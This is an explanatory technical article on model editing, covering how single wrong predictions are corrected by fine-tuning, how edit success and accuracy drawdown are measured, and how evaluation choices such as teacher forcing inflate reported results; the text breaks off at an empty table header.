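# Correcting individual wrong predictions in a trained model: edit success and accuracy drawdown

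## What it means to correct one wrong prediction in a trained model

Model editing means modifying a trained neural network to correct a wrong output while changing the rest of its behavior as little as possible. The network before the change is the base model, the procedure that changes it is the editor, and the edit example is the input the model gets wrong, paired with the correct output. An edit usually disturbs some other predictions too. Researchers measure this damage as drawdown, the loss of accuracy on held-out data (labeled examples not used in training or editing).

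On October 20, 2025, an image classifier that scans security-camera footage for firearms flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had a bag of chips. A lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). School safety officials canceled the alert within two minutes, but the principal passed the original image on, and police came anyway. The vendor, Omnilert, maintains that the system worked as designed, by sending a possible threat to human reviewers. Suppose the owner of such a detector wants it to classify this footage as "no gun". Three ordinary remedies are available, and each has a drawback.

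### Retrain, override or fine-tune

Retraining means adding the footage to the training set with the right label and training again from scratch. This may take an afternoon for a small classifier. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 computing budget on the final training runs of the models it released, and developers don't repeat runs of that size to correct one wrong answer.

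Besides costing money, retraining changes predictions that nobody meant to change. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained the same network several times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every run reached about 91.7 percent accuracy, yet two runs typically disagreed on about 8 percent of the test images. Even with the same starting weights and data order, runs on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7 percent, because the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. If two models are equally accurate, as many images go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so when they disagree on 8 percent of the test images, up to 4 percent of all test images can be newly wrong.

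Retraining changes more predictions where training data is scarce. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained chemistry classifiers on resampled versions of the same training set. Accuracy changed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between retrainings, while 8.0 to 21.8 percent of individual predictions flipped. Resampling changes the training set much more than adding one case does, so the CIFAR-10 figures are probably the better guide to the effect of retraining with one added case.

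A lookup table can correct one prediction without changing any others. The owner stores the input the model got wrong with its correct output, and the system checks the table before it runs the model. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that this override misses the same object from another viewpoint, or the same sentence in other words. In the Kenwood case, Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the perceived threat was the student's hand movement, not the bag of chips, according to The Baltimore Banner; the position and reflectiveness of the object also contributed. Another student making the same gesture on another evening will produce different pixels, and the table will have no entry for them.

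The remaining remedy is to fine-tune the model on the case it gets wrong. A network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, so moving all the weights a little way against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats such steps over many examples. Fine-tuning continues from already trained weights on new data, here a single example.

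Fine-tuning a model to correct one prediction is fast. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports less than a second per edit on large language models with its own fine-tuning recipe. But in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights, so a change that corrects one prediction can spoil others. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also reports that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit. The model learns the example but fails on rephrasings of it and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Mixing the original training data back in protects the unrelated answers better, but it requires keeping the whole training set, and in that paper's experiments the correction still did not carry over to rephrasings.

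### What an edit has to satisfy

Sinitsin and colleagues required an editor to be reliable, local and efficient. Reliable means that the edited model gives the desired output on the edit example. For a classifier, they required the log-probability of the model's top label minus that of the desired label to be no greater than zero, which holds only when the desired label has the highest probability. Local means that the edit changes the model's outputs on other inputs as little as possible, and efficient means that it uses little time and memory. Mitchell and colleagues added generality, meaning that the fix should also work on equivalent inputs.

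A lookup table scores perfectly on the other three criteria but fails generality, which is why generality belongs on the list. Generality is also the hardest to define, because someone has to decide which inputs count as equivalent. The running example in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* is a language model that names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. Correcting that answer should also change the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" but not the answer to a question about Messi's team. In slides for a 2022 conference talk, Mitchell and colleagues give a harder case, "Who is the UK deputy PM?", whose answer must stay the same even though the question shares nearly all its words with the edit example.

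For images, *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) tests generality by swapping in related pictures with the same meaning while the question stays fixed. A gun detector's near misses are more serious than a deputy prime minister. After the edit, other students making that gesture with a snack should pass, and a real pistol in the same position should still raise an alert. (Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over its alleged failure to detect a handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025.)

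More recent work keeps these requirements, under slightly different names, and broadens generality. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) requires an edited fact to hold in complex, unseen tasks, and describes current results as "far from satisfactory". *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) lists portability as a separate requirement, roughly meaning that the consequences of a corrected fact should change with it. For instance, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also change its answer about which language he speaks. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report over 90 percent accuracy on direct edits but barely above 50 percent on such consequences, even on the simplest benchmark task.

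So reliability alone is weak evidence that an edit is good. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that model editing, like an adversarial attack, searches for the smallest change that steers a model's output to a target. Either search can succeed through a shortcut unrelated to the meaning of the input.

### Why a fix spreads

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the edit example. One fine-tuning step subtracts η*g* from the weights, where η is the step size. Now take any other input with a known right answer, and let *g*′ be the gradient of the loss on that input. To first order, a small change in the weights changes this second loss by the inner product of *g*′ with the change (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). Substituting −η*g* for the change gives

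change in loss on the other input ≈ −η (*g*′ · *g*)

For the edit example itself, the inner product is the squared length of *g*, which cannot be negative, so the loss falls. For any other input, the loss falls if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as *g*, rises if the two point in opposing directions, and does not change to first order if they are perpendicular.

Generality and drawdown therefore both arise because an edit changes the model's predictions on other inputs. The edit improves the prediction for a rephrased question because the question's gradient resembles that of the edit example, but it worsens the prediction for a near miss whose gradient opposes the edit's. An editor that prevented all such spreading would work as a lookup table, correcting only the exact edit example.

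The approximation ignores terms of order η², so it holds only for small steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the same formula to trace how training examples affect later predictions. They tested it on a small network for handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images, measured one training step at a time. But they chose low learning rates for these experiments, and an edit often takes many steps or large ones.

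### An example with two weights

A linear classifier shows the effect exactly. Its weights are (1, −1). It multiplies each of the two input numbers by the corresponding weight, adds the products, and predicts "yes" if this score is positive and "no" otherwise. The input (1, 2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier predicts "no", but the right answer is "yes".

With the usual loss for such a classifier, the gradient on (1, 2) is a negative multiple of (1, 2), so fine-tuning for any number of steps adds some multiple c of (1, 2) to the weights. For example, c = 0.21 gives weights (1.21, −0.58), and c = 0.4 gives (1.4, −0.2). The score of any other input changes by c times its inner product with (1, 2).

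| Input | Right answer | Inner product with (1, 2) | Score before | Score after adding 0.21 × input | Score after adding 0.4 × input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2), the edit example | yes | 5 | −1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| (2, 3) | no | 8 | −1 | 0.68 | 2.2 |
| (1, 4) | no | 9 | −3 | −1.11 | 0.6 |
| (2, −1) | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both changes fix the edit example, but they also flip the prediction for (2, 3), which was correct. The larger change also flips the prediction for (1, 4). The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the edit example, so neither change affects its score.

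The edit breaks the two correct predictions for different reasons. Fixing the edit example takes a multiple above 0.2, but (2, 3) flips once the multiple passes 0.125, so no stopping point along this direction saves it. It is too similar to the edit example. The input (1, 4) flips only above one third, so stopping as soon as the edit example is corrected avoids this overshoot. Although (1, 4) has the larger inner product, it flips later because it started further from the boundary. This distance is the margin, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) likewise argues that when an image classifier is updated, correct predictions with smaller margins turn wrong more easily.

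No pair of weights classifies (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, −1) all correctly, so a better editor could have kept (2, 3) right only by getting another input wrong. If the classifier has a third weight, a constant added to every score, then the weights (0, −1) with a constant of 2.5 classify all four inputs correctly. Neural networks typically have far more weights than their task requires, and Sinitsin and colleagues credit this surplus for their ability to make networks easier to edit without hurting ordinary accuracy. In a large network, much of the damage may therefore come from the direction in which the editor changes the weights, and a better direction may exist.

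### The same effect in real networks

In the linear example, both inputs that the edit broke had the answer "no", which was also the model's output for (1, 2) before the edit. Sinitsin and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-10. When they edited an ordinarily trained network, most of the damage fell on images from the edited image's class before the edit.

In language models, it is harder to guess which other predictions a correction will break. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected one answer by FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, to a multiple-choice question about research methods. Before the update, the model had correctly judged two questions about losing weight quickly to be duplicates, but afterward it answered that they were not. Its raw score for "duplicates" had been only 0.07 higher than its score for "not". On the research-methods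 question, the update lowered the scores of both words by more than 3 points, which did no harm because neither was a plausible answer there. Roughly a tenth of that decrease carried over to the weight-loss questions, where the score for "duplicates" fell slightly more than the score for "not", enough to erase the 0.07 lead.

The size of the damage varied enormously. Fixing one error at a time by fine-tuning all the weights cost BART0, a smaller language model, 8.0 percent of its score on tasks from its earlier training, and cost FLAN-T5 less than 0.15 percent. (These are relative losses, and the edit examples and learning rates differed between the models, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

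Jin and Ren also tried to forecast which examples a model would start getting wrong after an edit, using a version of the first-order formula for raw scores. They measured the forecast by F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one score. On two models, it scored about 70 and 68 out of 100 when they tuned only the last layer, but 43 and 13 when they tuned all the weights. The forecast still used only last-layer similarity when all the weights were tuned, so the drop is stronger evidence against that approximation than against the first-order account.

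For a single fully connected layer, the gradient on one input is the outer product of the activations entering the layer and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Mitchell and colleagues built their editor on this fact. It also means that the inner product of two inputs' gradients equals the inner product of their activations times the inner product of their output gradients. Correcting the prediction on one input can therefore disturb the prediction on another through that layer's weights if their activations are similar, even when a human reader sees no connection between the inputs. If the activations are perpendicular, there is no such effect to first order.

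Tests on edited language models partly fit this picture. Qin and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between gradients correlated, at up to 0.85, with how well an edit carried over to facts that should change. The gradients for a statement and its negation were also very similar, which would explain why models edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". But the researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, which are the ones that matter for drawdown.

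Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, directly measured side effects on facts outside the edit, using three language models and five editors. They measured the size of the change in either direction, whereas Qin and colleagues measured gains and losses in probability, which may partly explain why their results differ. Gradient similarity predicted the size of the side effects moderately well, with rank correlations between about 0.3 and 0.7. Similarity of activations at one intermediate layer did better, at about 0.7 to 0.9. They chose the 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise the correlation for any predictor, so the correlations on randomly chosen facts could well be lower. Still, computing the activations takes only a partial forward pass per fact and no gradients, so a model's owner can rank thousands of inputs by their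 similarity to the edit example before changing any weights, and recheck the nearest ones afterwards.

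## How edit success and accuracy drawdown are measured

Researchers usually evaluate a model editor by the share of edits that work (edit success) and the accuracy the model loses as a result (accuracy drawdown). They define both measures in several ways, and the same editor can look nearly perfect or useless depending on the definitions.

Suppose a researcher tests an editor on N examples, where example i pairs an input xᵢ with the desired output yᵢ. The base model is f₀, and the model after edit i is fᵢ. If the edits are independent, each one starts from f₀, so fᵢ contains one edit. If they are sequential, edit i starts from fᵢ₋₁, so fᵢ contains up to i edits.

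### Counting successful edits

Sinitsin and colleagues count an edit as a success if the editor makes the desired label the model's top prediction within 10 gradient steps:

success rate = (number of edits with fᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ within 10 steps) / N

Their editor stops at the first step that meets the condition, so a successful edit may leave the desired label barely ahead of the runner-up. In the example with two weights, adding 0.21 times the input counts as a success, although the score is only 0.05 past the boundary.

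This success rate doesn't measure generality. Sinitsin and colleagues tested that separately, by editing a photograph and then checking the most similar image in the test set. Their edited models gave the new label to about 86 percent of altered copies of that second image. But they picked the second image by similarity alone. If it belonged to another class, giving it the new label was a mistake that raised the score.

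Mitchell and colleagues fold generality into the success rate itself. Their edit success is an average over the edit example and its rephrasings:

edit success = average of 1[fᵢ(x′) = y′] over the edit example and its rephrasings (x′, y′)

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With nine rephrasings, an editor that always fixes the edit example but never a rephrasing scores 10 percent, while one that does the reverse scores 90 percent. So a high score doesn't guarantee that the editor fixed the case the owner complained about.

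Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, report the edit example and its rephrasings separately. They also add a measure for sequential edits. After T edits,

success rate = (number of edits t with f_t(x_t) = y_t) / T

edit retention = (number of edits t with f_T(x_t) = y_t) / T

The success rate is the share of fixes that work immediately after the editor makes them, while edit retention is the share of all fixes that work in the final model. (The paper's formula for retention divides by T twice, evidently a misprint.) The two can differ widely. Huang and colleagues made about 60 successive corrections to a fact-checking model by fine-tuning all its weights, with a penalty on changes to its other outputs. The success rate was 100 percent and test accuracy rose slightly, but the final model kept only 49 percent of the corrections.

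They also count the edits needed to get through a long stream of cases. On one stream of questions, the base model made 2,766 mistakes. Fine-tuning required 2,821 edits, so it created more mistakes than it prevented, whereas their own editor required 2,308.

### Choosing which cases to edit

Many tests don't correct real mistakes. For CIFAR-10, Sinitsin and colleagues assigned each edited image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. One time in ten, the model already predicts that label, so the editor returns the model unchanged and the edit counts as a success with no drawdown. They report an average drawdown of 1.77 points for their best editor on an ordinarily trained network. The average would be about 1.97 points if it included only the edits that changed the model.

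The effect is much larger with fewer classes. Mitchell and colleagues say their fact-checking edits use random true-or-false labels, so an editor that did nothing would score about 50 percent. Their 76 percent for plain fine-tuning is therefore only about halfway between doing nothing and a perfect score.

Success on generated text should also be compared with the unedited model's score. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports such scores for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. On three of four sets of edits, the unedited model already scored between 19 and 32 percent on the edit examples. On zsRE, a widely used set of factual questions, it scored 27.4 percent on the rephrasings. An editor called GRACE scored 27.5 percent on the same rephrasings, only 0.1 percentage points higher, so almost none of its score can be credited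 to generalization from the edits.

Random labels also require unusual corrections. Sinitsin and colleagues point out that an image a model calls "plane" is much more likely to need changing to "bird" than to "truck". They therefore repeated their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs that are unusually hard for networks to classify. The pretrained model got fewer than 1 percent of them right, but the right label was usually among its top 100 predictions. For one network, the average drawdown was 2.80 points with random labels and 1.62 points with these photographs and their true labels. The edits also took fewer steps, presumably because the model already gave the right label some probability. So random labels can overstate the drawdown from realistic corrections, although photographs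 selected for their difficulty don't represent a model's typical mistakes either.

Huang and colleagues set aside part of the training data, ran the model on it, and edited only the cases it got wrong. Of these designs, this one is the closest to the situation of a model's owner. Because the model got every edited case wrong, edit success doesn't need to be corrected for predictions that already matched the label.

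### Measuring what an edit costs

Let a₀ be the base model's accuracy on held-out data and aᵢ its accuracy after edit i. Researchers measure accuracy drawdown in at least seven ways.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Signed drawdown | average of a₀ − aᵢ over the edits |
| Absolute drawdown | average size of a₀ − aᵢ, ignoring its sign |
| Test retention, after T sequential edits | a_T / a₀ |
| Perplexity increase, for language models | perplexity of fᵢ − perplexity of f₀ |
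| Broken predictions | share of held-out cases right before the edit and wrong after it |
| Changed predictions | share of held-out cases where fᵢ(x) differs from f₀(x) |
| KL divergence | average over inputs of Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / pᵢ(y)), where p₀ and pᵢ are the output probabilities before and after |

When drawdown is averaged over edits with its sign, gains in accuracy cancel losses. If one edit lowers accuracy by 2 points and another raises it by 2, the average signed drawdown is 0 and the average absolute drawdown is 2. Sinitsin and colleagues use the absolute version, which avoids this cancellation but counts gains in accuracy as damage.

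Some papers define drawdown as an absolute difference but report signed values. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training*, edit networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as products that customers buy together. They define drawdown as the mean absolute difference in test accuracy, but report values such as −0.21 and −0.32 points and interpret them as gains. An average of absolute differences cannot be negative, so these must be signed averages. In one case, they report a drawdown of −0.24 points with a standard deviation of 1.43 over 50 edits. Unless a few extreme edits produced that spread, a large minority of the edits reduced accuracy even though the average rose.

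**Broken predictions.** Cancellation also happens within a single edit, because repaired predictions offset broken ones, and taking absolute values doesn't prevent it. Suppose a classifier gets 9,370 of 10,000 held-out images right before an edit and 9,193 after it. The drawdown is 177 images, or 1.77 percentage points. The edit could have broken 177 predictions and repaired none, or broken 300 and repaired 123. It could have broken as many as 807 if it repaired all 630 that were wrong before. The accuracies before and after the edit are the same in all these cases, so to count broken predictions, the tester has to store the prediction for every held-out input before the edit and compare it with the new one.

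In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made this count for some manual edits. Their ImageNet classifier scores an image on thousands of named concepts, such as "a green color", then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. To correct a wrong prediction of "cricket" to "grasshopper", they increased the weight from "a green color" to "grasshopper" and reduced its weight to "cricket" by the same amount.

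Five edits of this kind changed ten weights and raised validation accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 percent. Net accuracy therefore shows no drawdown, even though the edits broke 17 predictions while correcting 38. Whether the edits are worth making depends on which predictions they broke, since 17 missed pistols in a gun detector would outweigh 38 fewer false alarms.

The apparent size of the gain from these edits also depends on the denominator. A net gain of 21 images is 0.04 percentage points on the full validation set of 50,000 images. Oikarinen and colleagues also express it as 4.2 percent of the 500 validation images in the ten classes whose weights they changed. They report these five edits because the edits helped on the validation images, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

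Huang and colleagues divide test accuracy after the edits by test accuracy before them. This ratio makes tasks of different difficulty look comparable, but the same ratio can mean very different numbers of additional wrong answers. One editor in their comparison retained 91.6 percent of the fact-checking model's accuracy and 90.1 percent of a question-answering model's, so by this measure it did slightly more damage to question answering. But the base accuracies were 76.9 and 23.1 percent, so the losses were about 6.5 percentage points in fact-checking and 2.3 in question answering.

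**Perplexity.** A model that generates free text has no single right answer to score, so Mitchell and colleagues measure its drawdown in perplexity. The model reads real text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(next token))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. An increase of 1 is hard to interpret without the starting value, because it is a 10 percent rise from 10 but only a 2 percent rise from 50.

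**KL divergence.** Accuracy also stays the same when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another. One question-answering model in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* was right on about 25 percent of questions, so an edit could replace the other three quarters of its answers with different wrong ones without increasing drawdown. KL divergence compares the full output probabilities, so it can detect these changes.

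KL divergence does not show whether any prediction flipped. If a two-class model's probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 and the prediction stays the same. If they move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the prediction flips. A model owner who cares about decisions also needs the count of broken predictions.

### Held-out data near the edit and far from it

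All these measures depend on which held-out data the tester uses. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Sinitsin and colleagues, accuracy fell most on the edited image's original class, which makes up only a tenth of the test set. If that class accounted for all of a 1.77-point drawdown, its accuracy would drop by 17.7 points, and a test set without it would show no damage. Footage of empty corridors would be similarly useless for checking an edit to a gun detector. The owner needs footage of students making similar gestures while holding various objects, including pistols.

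Tests of edited language models often use questions unrelated to the edit. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of an edit about the photographer Grete Stern's husband, which they check with a question about when a clock tower in London was built. CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits, uses more closely related questions. These are about other subjects with the same true answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* If an edit changes a person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the test question is where another employee of the Illinois institute works.

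Yang and colleagues ran the same editors on zsRE and CounterFact. After single edits to Llama-3-8b by fine-tuning, the conventional locality score was 95.3 percent on zsRE and 24.3 percent on CounterFact. Both the edits and the questions differ between the two sets, so the distance between edits and questions may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that single edits generally have little effect on other abilities, but their own CounterFact results for fine-tuning contradict that.

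### Reading success against drawdown

Edit success and drawdown have to be read together, because an editor that does nothing has no drawdown. Mitchell and colleagues report that an older editor, KnowledgeEditor, had less than 0.1 points of drawdown on an 11-billion-weight model, but its edit success was only 4 percent.

Most editors have a setting, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty, that trades edit success against accuracy drawdown. Jiang and colleagues vary such a setting and plot each result as a point, with drawdown on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical, so the top left corner is best. The better of two editors is the one whose curve is further left at the success rate the application needs. If the curves cross, which editor is better depends on that rate.

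Published tables often give only one point per editor. On GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, Mitchell and colleagues report these:

| Editor | Edit success | Perplexity increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 55% | 0.195 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40% | 0.026 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% | 0.137 |
| MEND, their own editor | 81% | 0.057 |

On this test, MEND beats plain fine-tuning on both measures. Fine-tuning with the penalty succeeds half as often as MEND but causes less than half the drawdown. Comparing their drawdown at the same success rate would require the rest of both curves. Sinitsin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring at least 95 percent success from every optimizer, then tuning each for the lowest drawdown.

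### How teacher forcing inflated success on generated text

For a classifier, the top label shows whether an edit worked. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and many tests of editing give it part of the correct answer. Suppose the desired answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Under teacher forcing, the tester checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm" after the question, then whether it predicts "Conrad" after the question and "Wilhelm", and so on. Each check starts from the correct earlier words, even if the model got them wrong. In real use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, so one mistake can lead to more.

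Teacher forcing inflates the scores of partly wrong answers, because tests usually give credit token by token. If the model always picks its most probable token, an answer that is right at every position under teacher forcing is also the answer it would start with on its own, so that score is not inflated. Teacher forcing also ends the answer at the correct length, which hides anything the model would have added.

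Yang and colleagues measured how much these conventions had inflated published results. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering datasets. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. They applied six editors (five on Llama-3-8b), one independent edit at a time, and scored each edit under two sets of rules.

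Conventional evaluation gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for each matching token. Realistic evaluation puts a task instruction before the question, lets the model generate until it stops, and uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the whole answer is right.

On QAEdit, average success was 95.6 percent under the conventional rules and 38.9 percent under the realistic ones. (The 38.5 percent in the paper's abstract is for only one of the three models, Llama-2-7b-chat.) On rephrased questions, the average fell from 77.9 to 35.1 percent. Little of the drop is due to the new questions, because success on edit examples also fell on the older sets, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

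Yang and colleagues then varied the rules in controlled tests on Llama-3-8b. Each row below changes one more rule and keeps the changes above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT calculate a weight change directly, and GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory.

| Scoring rule | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional rules | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
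| Add a task instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The largest drop for every editor except GRACE came from letting the model end its own answers, although the abstract singles out teacher forcing. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name many times. Another gave the desired answer, April 1st, and then wrote that April Fools' Day "ends at noon on April 2nd". GRACE lost most of its success when an instruction preceded the question, which is a failure of generality.

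For the last row, the judging model was told to count a repeated answer as incorrect, but a program that keeps only the first few words of the output would recover some of these cases. The row above is probably the better guide for such a program, while the last row is the better guide for a chatbot that shows users everything the model writes. Success rates for classifiers of images or graph nodes are unaffected, because these classifiers output a single label.

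Results were much worse for sequential edits. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, using questions that all three models originally got wrong. Under the realistic rules, success averaged 9.3 percent across all editors and models. FT-M reached 40.5 percent, and the others averaged about 2.8 percent. (In the paper's text, the 9.3 percent average excludes FT-M, but the figure matches its table only if FT-M is included.) These scores appear to come from the final model, so they would measure what Huang and colleagues call edit retention.

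Locality averaged 21.3 percent, mostly because GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, though it retained almost none of its edits. The other editors' locality averaged about 4 percent. Even when edits were grouped into batches, no batch size gave more than 30 percent success on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits.

Yang and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof rather than a survey of every editor and model, and they tested no model above 8 billion weights. Later work has taken up their criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats success under free generation as a core metric and cites their study as the reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* subtracts the rate of hallucinated answers from the rate of correct ones. For three editors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced raw scores between 65 and 93 percent to average differences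 of 12 to 18 points.

Teacher forcing also distorts measurements of damage. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any edit, 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to test locality. The model's answer matched the reference answer on only about 33 percent. On the rest, it scored 37.6 percent under teacher forcing, barely less than the 40.6 percent it scored on the questions where its answer matched. Some of that score comes from the wording of the reference answer itself, since a model given "Massachusetts" will often predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question.

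A locality score of this kind can therefore stay well above zero after an edit has erased the knowledge it is supposed to check. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping the reference answers and comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. Their baseline is the KL divergence at the end of the question, before any part of an answer.

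## Fine-tuning on the single flawed case: optimizer, weights and stopping point

The simplest editor fine-tunes the base model on the edit example until the desired label ranks first, and then stops. Sinitsin and colleagues define it as a loop:

1. Run the model on the edit example. If the desired label has the highest probability, return the current weights.
2. If the editor has already taken 10 steps, return the current weights and count the edit as a failure.
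3. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the edit loss, subtract α times this gradient from the weights, and go back to step 1.

The edit loss is the difference in log-probability from their reliability requirement. Both log-probabilities contain the same normalizing term, which cancels, so the loss is just the gap between two raw scores:

edit loss = score of the top label − score of the desired label

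Each step narrows this gap regardless of the other labels. If a third label overtakes both, it becomes the top label and the next step reduces its lead.

The step size α determines how far the editor overshoots. In the earlier example with two weights, each step adds α times (1, 2) to the weights. With α = 0.07, the editor stops after three steps, at 0.21, and breaks only the prediction for (2, 3), which would have broken wherever it stopped. With α = 0.19, one step falls just short, so the editor takes a second and stops at 0.38, which is past one third and flips the prediction for (1, 4) too. Smaller steps overshoot less but need more passes through the model.

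When an editor stops at the first success, a small change in the image can undo the fix. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, continue for longer, until the cross-entropy loss drops below 0.01 or 100 steps have passed. That loss is the negative log-probability of the desired label, so 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 99 percent.

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in medical-image classifiers with an editor that first optimizes a target for the model's internal activations. More optimization steps fixed more of the errors but also lowered test accuracy further. A model's owner who has a few altered copies of the misclassified image (cropped, darkened, shifted) could choose an intermediate stopping point by stopping as soon as the model ranks the desired label first on all of them.

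### The optimizer

The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Sinitsin and colleagues compared six optimizers on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network they had trained on CIFAR-10 to a test error of 6.3 percent. They made 1,000 independent edits with each optimizer, using the settings and editing the part of the network that gave the lowest drawdown.

| Optimizer | Drawdown (points) | Success rate | Average steps |
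| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | 3.8 | 98.8% | 3.54 |
| Gradient descent, scaled by the size of the first gradient | 2.81 | 99.1% | 3.91 |
| RProp | 1.99 | 100% | 2.99 |
| RMSProp | 1.77 | 100% | 3.11 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 2.42 | 96.0% | 5.60 |
| Adam | 19.4 | 100% | 3.86 |

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. RProp uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. In this experiment, the average started from the first gradient, so dividing by it on the first step left roughly the sign of each gradient. Most edits took only about three steps, so RMSProp and RProp updated the weights in nearly the same way, which probably explains why their drawdowns are so close.

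Sinitsin and colleagues observe that these two methods disturb other predictions less, but they don't explain why. Part of the gap in the table comes from the choice of weights, since plain gradient descent did best when editing the whole network and RMSProp did best when editing one part of it. But RMSProp also has a smaller drawdown when both edit the whole network, 2.29 points compared with 3.8.

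Momentum adds a fraction of the previous steps to the current one. In ordinary training, this averages out the differences between batches over thousands of steps. Sinitsin and colleagues attribute the poor results of momentum and Adam to edits ending before the momentum term can accumulate useful statistics. An edit also repeats the same example at every step, so there are no differences between batches to average out. This explanation fits the lower success rate and larger number of steps for gradient descent with momentum, but it fits the drawdown less well, because momentum lowered it from 3.8 to 2.42 points.

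The result for Adam is hard to believe. Adam combines momentum with scaling like RMSProp's. When Sinitsin and colleagues tuned the momentum coefficient without restriction, it went to zero, which made Adam equivalent to RMSProp, so they required a value of at least 0.1. At 0.1, Adam still behaves much like RMSProp over four steps, so a well-tuned Adam should not have had eleven times RMSProp's drawdown. The paper's text also says that Adam improves on plain gradient descent, though less than RMSProp does, whereas the table shows it doing five times worse than plain gradient descent. The 19.4 could be a misprint or a failure of tuning, and either way it is weak evidence against Adam. RMSProp remains the better default for a short edit, and Yang, Huang and colleagues also used it for most gradient-based editors they compared.

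### Which weights to change

An editor can leave most of the network frozen and change only some layers. ResNet-18 has an initial convolutional layer, four groups of layers called chains, and a final layer that computes the class scores. Sinitsin and colleagues measured drawdown on CIFAR-10 when they edited one chain at a time:

| Weights edited | Plain gradient descent | RMSProp |
| --- | --- | --- |
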